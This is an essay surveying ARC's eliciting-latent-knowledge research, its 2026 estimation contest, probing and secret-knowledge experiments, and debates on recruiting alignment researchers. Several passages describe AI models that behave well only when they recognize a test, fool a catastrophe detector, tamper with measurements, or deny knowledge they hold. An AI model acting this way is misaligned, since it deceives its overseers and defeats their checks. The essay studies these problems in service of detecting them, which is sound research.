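The contest closed on October 17, with winners due on November 15. The best public account of Phase 2 is 504aldo's *Everything we tried*, published in September with the complete code of an entry then around tenth place. The entry then scored about 200 times better than plain sampling could on the new networks. Both figures come from the public leaderboard, which doesn't decide the final ranking.

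The method is the kind ARC had hoped people would find. A network with 1,024 neurons per layer has about a billion third cumulants, one for every combination of three neurons. ARC's published algorithm for tracking them would have used 3.7 times the budget. But only about a million of them, those in which at least two of the three neurons are the same, are used in calculating the next layer. 504aldo calculated these accurately and stored the rest in compressed form, which reduced the squared error to about a ninetieth of the starter program's. Adding an approximate fourth cumulant, with one fitted number per layer, then halved the error.

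Claude wrote all the code, while 504aldo chose the directions, ran the experiments and checked the results. The release also lists 25 failed ideas, each with a measurement, and this list might save other entrants more time than the code.

After the release, one commenter counted 13 exact copies of the program under other people's names. Someone else reduced the computation it needed by changing one setting, which improved the score by 3.5%, and said the release had shown them where to look. Another entrant tested one of 504aldo's claims and got a different result because the two had measured different quantities. Their exchange also led 504aldo to correct a mislabeled result.

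The copies suggest how openness can lead people to crowd onto one approach, as in the TopCoder contest. The correction was possible only because the method was public. But 504aldo published partly because overtaking the leaders no longer seemed possible, and so had little to lose by sharing. The first-place entry's score was about half as large, and 504aldo didn't know how that entry worked. If people share only when they have given up on winning, the second-best methods in a score contest will tend to become public first.

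### The prize for ideas

Under the Alignment Research Center's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026), scores counted, but staff would also give a separate prize to the method that most improved their understanding of the problem. They preferred new ways of using a network's structure to heavy sampling, carefully tuned constants or indecipherable code. Entrants had to tie each write-up to one graded program so the judges could check that the idea worked.

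This is easier than judging ELK proposals, since a measured improvement backs up the explanation. Scores also reduce the reading, because ARC planned to start with the highest-scoring entries and look at roughly the top ten. Some reduction was necessary because language models make it easy to produce long reports, which the judges still have to understand. In the discussion under *Phase 1 Report, Submission 327801*, an 82-page document, the organizers asked participants to polish their write-ups by hand and make them easier to review.

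Filtering by score can hide a good idea, however. In Phase 1, a team called Puffi developed a new non-sampling method that cut the error of the standard third-cumulant method by 77% on deep networks. This was the kind of progress ARC wanted, but the method's score was about 18 times worse than that of the team's best sampling entry, so a judge who read only the top entries could have missed it. Puffi's strong sampling entry made it more likely that somebody would read the team's other work. A newcomer who submitted only the non-sampling method might have been overlooked.

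Another participant, trim_qewas, replaced parts of a program's calculation with the true values to see how much anyone could gain by estimating those parts better. These tests ruled out 54 families of methods as ways to reach the top of the leaderboard. The participant's own score was only middling, and a leaderboard can't reward someone for showing that other people's plans won't work, whereas ARC's judges in the ELK contest could pay directly for a new counterexample.

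### When the score measures something else

ARC's score also measures something easier than what ARC ultimately wants to know. Sampling is good at estimating averages, since every input provides some information, but it is very bad at detecting rare events. If a network did something dangerous on one input in a billion, a random sample of 66,048 inputs would have less than a 0.01% chance of including such a case. ARC is studying other methods partly because they might still work for rare events. A sampling method could therefore win Phase 1 without helping much with the problem that motivated the contest.

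The organizers can try to fix this by changing the score, as they did for Phase 2. But if they choose networks that favor a certain approach, its success is weaker evidence that the approach is best in general. Phase 1 showed that ARC's expectation was at least premature for deep, narrow networks, and Phase 2 gave strong evidence for it on wider ones. Neither phase could settle which method is the best possible, because a contest can only identify the best method submitted.

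ARC has also got outside help without a contest, by collaborating directly with OpenAI. On December 4, 2026, *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie et al., 2026) reported that an internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample to one of ARC's broader conjectures, that some non-sampling method can always do strictly better than sampling. When a question is this exact, one capable collaborator may be enough, and nobody has to design a score or read hundreds of entries.

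The 2022 judges could reward a promising definition, a new counterexample or a useful clarification, but they could not confirm that a strategy was sound. The 2026 grader could reliably rank any number of programs, but only by their estimates of an average. ARC could steer that contest toward cumulant methods because it already knew what kind of method it wanted, whereas nobody yet knows what kind of idea to steer people toward for ELK.

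## Research on eliciting latent knowledge since 2022, and who should do it

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has kept a small research staff and publishes much of what they find. ARC still describes its current work as the most promising approach to the agenda in its 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). But its researchers have made their questions more precise mainly by moving further from the report's example of a diamond in a vault. Other groups have tested practical methods on language models, in settings where the experimenters already know the right answers.

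### From honest reporters to unusual reasons

In its 2021 report, ARC looked for a way to train a reporter that translates the predictor's knowledge into human terms. Its next idea, *mechanistic anomaly detection*, is meant to avoid this translation. In ordinary training cases, the predictor forecasts that the camera will show a diamond because the diamond is in the room. Under a new plan, it might forecast the same footage because a thief has put a picture in front of the camera. A program that could detect that the reason had changed would flag the plan without having to find the predictor's concept of a diamond.

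One line of research on eliciting latent knowledge needs a precise account of what counts as a reason for a model's behavior. Nobody can prove much about a large neural network, so in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu proposed formalizing the rougher arguments that mathematicians use when they have no proof. For example, about 1 in 21 whole numbers near a billion is prime. If you presume that *n* and *n* + 2 are prime independently of each other, both should be prime for about 1 in 430 values of *n* in that range. Reasoning like this leads mathematicians to expect infinitely many twin primes. But it gives the same estimate for *n* and *n* + 1, one of which is always even, so they can't both be prime. A good theory of heuristic arguments therefore has to let people revise an estimate when someone points out such structure.

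Xu discussed the research plan on the podcast AXRP (2023). The hope was that such a theory would define an anomaly mathematically. Researchers would still have to connect anomalies to bad behavior, because a plan can work for a new reason and be harmless, for instance by protecting the diamond with a better kind of lock.

In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), ARC researcher Mike Winer gives his own view of the agenda. He writes that nobody has yet turned anomaly detection into a well-defined conjecture, and that he can't begin to explain how it would work. ARC has mostly set anomaly detection aside.

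ARC's researchers had more success with a narrower task, estimating how often a small language model produces a particular rare output. According to *Low probability estimation*, a talk from October 2025, methods that used the model's internal workings beat random sampling. Sampling that deliberately picks inputs likely to produce the rare output did even better. The team then turned to simpler networks and a more general question.

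### Competing with sampling

In *ARC progress update*, Eric Neyman (2025) explains why ARC cares about beating random sampling. Suppose developers build a catastrophe detector, perhaps a group of AI models that investigates each action at length. They then train their main model so that the detector almost never fires, even on inputs chosen to set it off. To do this, they need to know how often the detector would fire, and random sampling is hopeless for very rare events.

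Knowing the detector's structure makes it much easier to estimate how often it fires. If it fires only when three independent conditions all hold, and each holds one time in a million, the probability that it fires is 10⁻¹⁸. Someone who knows about the conditions can estimate each one's probability separately with a few million tests, while someone who doesn't would need about 10¹⁸.

ARC's *matching sampling principle* generalizes this. ARC claims that for every type of network, some estimator that reasons from the weights can do at least as well as random sampling in the same time. The estimator also receives an explanation of the network's structure, which may be as large as the network and as hard for a person to read. ARC expects an estimator that always matches sampling to do far better than sampling on highly structured networks, including trained ones.

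One flaw in the first version was that the explanation could simply contain the answer. ARC now requires the estimator to answer randomly chosen questions about the network, so the explanation can't list every answer in advance.

The principle also requires the estimator to be *mechanistic*, a word that ARC uses without a formal definition. Roughly, the estimator can't assume that unchecked inputs behave like checked ones. Suppose a program accepts a million possible inputs, a rough argument suggests it outputs 1 on half of them, and it outputs 1 on all 100 that you check. Sampling gives an estimate of 100%. A mechanistic estimator counts those 100 and keeps its estimate of one half for the rest, which gives 50.005%. Raising the estimate further requires a reason based on the program's structure. This restriction is a disadvantage when the program does behave the same way on unchecked inputs,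 but ARC wants it for cases where an AI might behave well only when it recognizes a test.

By late 2025, Neyman and his colleagues had methods that competed with sampling on several exact problems, including the fraction of a sphere that satisfies a set of random linear inequalities. The main result on neural networks came in May 2026. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studied the simple layered networks that ARC later used in its white-box contest. To reach a squared error of about ε² on a network with *n* neurons per layer, sampling takes time proportional to *n*²/ε², while the paper's best method takes time proportional to *n*/ε², so doubling the width roughly doubles the method's advantage.

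The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, a small target error and polynomial activation functions (the rule each neuron applies to its total). The experiments used the same activation function as the contest's networks. With 256 neurons per layer, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 on two layers and 10 to 100 on four. On eight layers, they began to lose to sampling at their most detailed setting. It is still an open question whether any mechanistic method can match sampling as networks get deeper.

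The test on rare events matters more for safety. Wu and colleagues estimated how often a network's final value would exceed a threshold, and compared their method with drawing about 5,700 random samples. If the true probability is one in 570,000, a sample of that size has a 1% chance of containing such an event. With similar computation, their method estimated probabilities that low with a typical error under 30%.

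They also used the estimates to train a small network to imitate another, without running either on sample inputs. This worked, but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training.

All of these guarantees are for networks with random weights. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) compares its plan to a proof by induction, in which random networks are the base case and each step of training is the inductive step. Training can create unusual patterns that the current method ignores, so the estimator would need advice that identifies them and changes as the network learns. ARC has some ideas about what form this advice might take, but Winer writes that ARC doesn't fully understand any nontrivial problem of this kind.

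This research also falls short of ELK because even a perfect estimator would only show how often the detector fires. If a thief's fake diamond fools every investigator, the detector doesn't fire and the estimated probability of a catastrophe stays near zero. Neyman acknowledges that a model smarter than the detector could fool it, which is very close to the problem ARC started with in 2021, but mostly leaves that problem for later.

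### Objections, and ARC's replies in 2026

A researcher who left ARC in January 2025 published a detailed critique of its agenda. His main worry was facts that have no explanation inside a model. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because the training data did, and nothing in its weights explains why a man of that name became president. An explanation of the model has to include this as a brute fact. But then it might also include "the model behaves well whenever we ask it to" as a brute fact, and a deceptive model would produce the same regularity.

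He also doubted that a program searching for explanations would stop at the right point. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity explains both. A program that is rewarded for deeper explanations might work on rediscovering Newton's theory and never get to the deception. Some explanations also have to refer to goals. "The staff want to keep the shelves full" is a good explanation of why a shop has food, but "the AI wants the camera to show a diamond" fits both an honest AI and one that tampers with the camera.

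Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, replied that the plan had changed. ARC now wants to explain everything inside a computation and to accept brute facts only about the outside data. It also prefers simple facts, such as "Obama follows Barack", which takes very few parameters to store. "This model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a method that looks for simple facts shouldn't choose it. ARC no longer tries to decide which behaviors deserve an explanation. It hopes to build a single explanation during training and leave unstructured detail to the estimator, which can examine more of it as its computing budget grows.

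He conceded more about goals. If an AI builds another AI to guard the diamond, ARC's methods don't guarantee that the second AI is trustworthy, and the first AI may not know whether it is.

The replies turn a vague worry into a claim that ARC can test, but they describe a plan rather than a result. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) describes two bets behind the plan. He thinks it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but he sees a less than 50% chance that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

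ARC can't yet explain even the simplest trained networks it has tried, a collection of tiny models called AlgZoo. One reader replied to Christiano that they had a method that computed the exact accuracy of a 432-parameter AlgZoo model from its weights, but that the code was private because it could be misused. The claim is of little help to anyone else until somebody outside can run the code.

Other readers asked how an explanation of a computation could refer to things outside it. A mechanism that responds to "diamond" might be tracking diamonds, pictures of diamonds or the habits of the people who labeled the data. Christiano's idea, which he calls "far from a complete story," is to define the presence of a diamond as whatever causes a certain pattern in our observations.

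### Experiments with trained models

The best-known attempt to find truth inside a language model came from outside ARC. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Collin Burns and colleagues turned each question into two statements, one with the answer "yes" and one with "no". They then trained a probe, a simple function *p* of the model's internal state, to minimize

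[*p*(yes) − (1 − *p*(no))]² + min{*p*(yes), *p*(no)}²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalizes the uninformative answer of 0.5 for both statements. The method needs no human labels, so it is attractive for questions that people can't answer. Across six models and ten datasets, it was on average 4 percentage points more accurate than asking the model directly.

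But features other than truth also satisfy the formula. Suppose half the questions end with the word "banana". A probe that gives "yes" a probability of 1 on those questions and 0 on the others, and does the opposite for "no", has a loss of zero. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that any yes-or-no feature of the questions has such a probe. When they added distracting features to the text, the method often found those instead of the answer. Whether a person would believe the answer is "yes" is also a yes-or-no feature, so the human simulator has zero loss too.

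In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Alex Mallen and colleagues trained models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, so that the models' answers differed from their knowledge in a known way. The best probe recovered 89% of the gap in performance between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train it. This is encouraging evidence that knowledge of easy cases can carry over to harder ones. But the experimenters could label even the hard questions, and a model that has learned an extra rule about Bob may have kept its original knowledge in a form that is easy to read.

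*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), by Fabien Roger and colleagues, is closer to the SmartVault. Its four datasets contain cases where every measurement looks good, and the task is to determine whether the outcome was good or something had tampered with the measurements. The methods beat simple baselines on most datasets but fell short of the best possible performance. However, people designed the tampering and could therefore recognize it.

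Later tests tried to uncover facts that models conceal. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues trained three families of models to use a fact, such as the user being a woman, but deny knowing it. Another model then tried to guess the fact. In most settings, the most effective technique was to write the beginning of the first model's reply and let it continue. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) used a less artificial test: Chinese models that developers had trained to avoid politically sensitive subjects. Several techniques made the answers more truthful, but none removed all the falsehoods.

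In these tests, the hidden knowledge is something a person could state and check, and the model can already express it in words. A predictor in ELK's worst case may represent the world in terms that no human uses, and getting it to finish a sentence wouldn't help if it has never learned to connect those terms with language. The experiments can expose a weak method and may well help with present-day AI, but they can't show that a method would work in the worst case.

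### Few people or many approaches?

Researchers disagree about whether more people would help with problems like these. The dispute came up again in 2026 in the comments under *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a mathematician's appeal to reach colleagues before they join AI companies. One commenter doubted that anyone can point newcomers to the parts of alignment that matter. In his experience, people don't seem inclined to stay with a difficult question for years instead of settling for an easier one. He thought that even three times as much alignment research as was done in the past two decades would not come close to a solution, though he added that he might be deluded.

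Wei Dai, who has written about AI risk for many years, worried that average strategic judgment falls as more people join the field, because the people with the best judgment saw the problem early. The mathematician replied that the average may not matter, because large institutions can work well when many technically skilled people defer to a few with good judgment. Dai answered that even the early group's judgment was far from good enough. As an example, he said that nobody wrote down the distinction between safety problems that outsiders can easily recognize and those they can't until late 2025, though it seems obvious in retrospect.

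Dai's example also counts against leaving the subject to the early group, since they missed the distinction for years. But newcomers who come to work on safety may end up making AI more capable. Most of mathematics has no parallel to this harm, because a failed proof doesn't make the theorem any harder to prove.

The opposite view is that the field has too few approaches. *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment*, from the alignment organization Conjecture, attributes this to barriers that keep people out. Newcomers wrongly believe they need to master mathematics, philosophy and machine learning before they start, and those who do start get almost no feedback. In 2022 Conjecture ran Refine, an incubator that was supposed to produce researchers with their own, radically different agendas.

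Five participants, four from continental Europe and one from Southeast Asia, received a stipend for three months. They spent two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and on the basic ideas of alignment, then ten weeks proposing ideas, getting feedback and writing. Their mentor was a generalist, because a specialist might have drawn them toward an existing agenda.

The program's organizer scored the result as zero out of five in *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022). Two participants were pursuing their own research ideas, but these were not radically different from established approaches. One was still developing an idea, one had found an opportunity to help the field grow, and one wanted more training. The five participants published about 25 posts, and all said they would highly recommend the program.

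Refine, with five people over three months, was too small and too short for us to learn much from its results. Even if each person had a 10% chance of founding a new agenda, which would be an impressive rate, a program of this size would produce none 59% of the time. Refine is better evidence about recruitment. The organizer advertised on websites and discussion channels connected with effective altruism and the rationalist community, and the applicants were alike in many ways. He wrote that those channels were never going to bring in a linguist or a sociologist. Many entries to ARC's ELK contest also explored the same ideas. Inviting more people doesn't bring in more approaches if they all have similar backgrounds.

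Conjecture planned no second cohort. The organizer had come to doubt the goal of training people to find new directions, because it leaves the hardest question, what needs doing, to somebody else. He also thought another program, SERI MATS, was training researchers well. MATS pairs each newcomer with a mentor, so it mostly adds people to existing lines of work.

### Splitting the problem first

A third position is that large numbers of researchers will help only after somebody has divided the problem. One proposal separates alignment into two tasks: building an AI that can optimize any mathematical function it is given, and writing down human values as such a function. Ordinary computer scientists could then work on the first task without agreeing about the second. But the function would have to refer to things in the world, like diamonds and people, and ELK researchers don't know how to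 define such references.

ARC's current agenda is a more developed attempt to divide up the problem. Winer lists four necessary parts and an optional fifth, anomaly detection. He calls the search for estimators that match sampling "extremely parallelizable". ARC could ask one academic to extend its results to transformers, the networks behind language models, and another to study Turing machines. He is less hopeful about delegating the rest. The work on real-world data has become a series of bounded technical questions, but outsiders would need too much background to start on them. Specifying what an aligned model should aim for requires a strong grasp of both ARC's methods and the wider field, and he thinks few people have both.

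Several groups have begun to hand out problems of the first kind. In *contributing to an open problems list*, Kumar (2025) asked an online group in July to help collect problems for an alignment theory conference. ARC had already contributed questions about heuristic arguments. The Logic reports that MAISI, a program with an initial $10 million from the funder Coefficient Giving, will bring up to 30 mathematics faculty to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester.

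The closest thing to a Polymath project is probably a public repository called Math for AI Safety. In the survey *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) invites mathematicians with no background in AI safety to choose an open problem from their own field and submit solutions, corrections or new problems. While he was writing the survey, Claude and GPT generated more than 100 pages of open problems, which the repository organizes into eight research agendas.

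One of the problems concerns programs that each cooperate if they can prove the other program will. A real program can't search forever, so suppose each considers only proofs of up to *k* symbols. Two copies will cooperate once *k* is large enough, and Levine asks how large *k* must be. A newcomer could begin by writing two such programs in a simple logical system and finding the smallest *k* that works. Somebody else could then try to prove how that smallest *k* grows as the programs get longer.

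This is a good problem for strangers to work on together, and MIRI's researchers had to spend years on the concepts before anyone could state it. Like the website of Erdős problems, though, the repository offers many people many problems instead of getting them to work together on one. In the discussion of mathematicians and AI, somebody asked whether an earlier strategy of turning alignment questions into appealing mathematical puzzles had ever drawn anyone into the field or produced useful work. Levine answered by announcing his repository, which was too new to have results.

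Such lists also start from questions someone has already made precise. A proposal on Manifund, a site where donors fund research, seeks to formalize AI safety research in Lean, but concedes that the theoretical field is held back more by a shortage of good definitions and conjectures than by the difficulty of proofs. AI agents may worsen this imbalance. *affine a retrospective* predicts that they will keep improving fastest at "in-frame" research, where people can easily specify the task and reward good performance.

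### How ELK and its subproblems compare

The problems that researchers have derived from ELK are much easier to organize work around than ELK itself.

| Problem | Statable? | Checkable? | Divisible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELK in the worst case | Partly, without a definition of knowledge | People can recognize failures but not certify success | Not cleanly |
| Mechanistic anomaly detection | Not yet | Not until somebody states it | Not yet |
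| Matching sampling on trained networks | Mostly, but the form of the explanation is open | Yes for common events, with difficulty for rare ones | Partly |
| Matching sampling on random networks | Yes, except for the word "mechanistic" | Yes, by proof or by measuring the error | Yes, by type of network |
| Finding hidden knowledge in test models | Yes | Yes, because the experimenter has the answers | Yes, by model, dataset and method |

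Leaving "mechanistic" undefined does little harm when a small team knows what it is looking for. It matters more in an open contest, because entrants will use whatever scores well, as they did when they used sampling in Phase 1 of ARC's contest.

Trained networks are harder to grade because the most important estimates are the hardest to check. Researchers can test an estimate of a network's average output by running the network many times. They can't do this for a failure that happens once in 10¹⁸ runs, so they would have to rely on the method's accuracy on more common events or on a proof about the method.

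The problems in the lower rows have better grades partly because they leave out what makes ELK difficult. The threshold in Wu and colleagues' test of rare events is an exact number, and Mallen and colleagues knew the correct answer to every question that their models got wrong. Nobody has proved that a solution to either problem would yield an honest reporter. A proof would require a mathematical statement that is true when the diamond is in the vault and false when the camera only shows one. Since 2021, ARC has been trying either to find such a statement or to avoid needing it.
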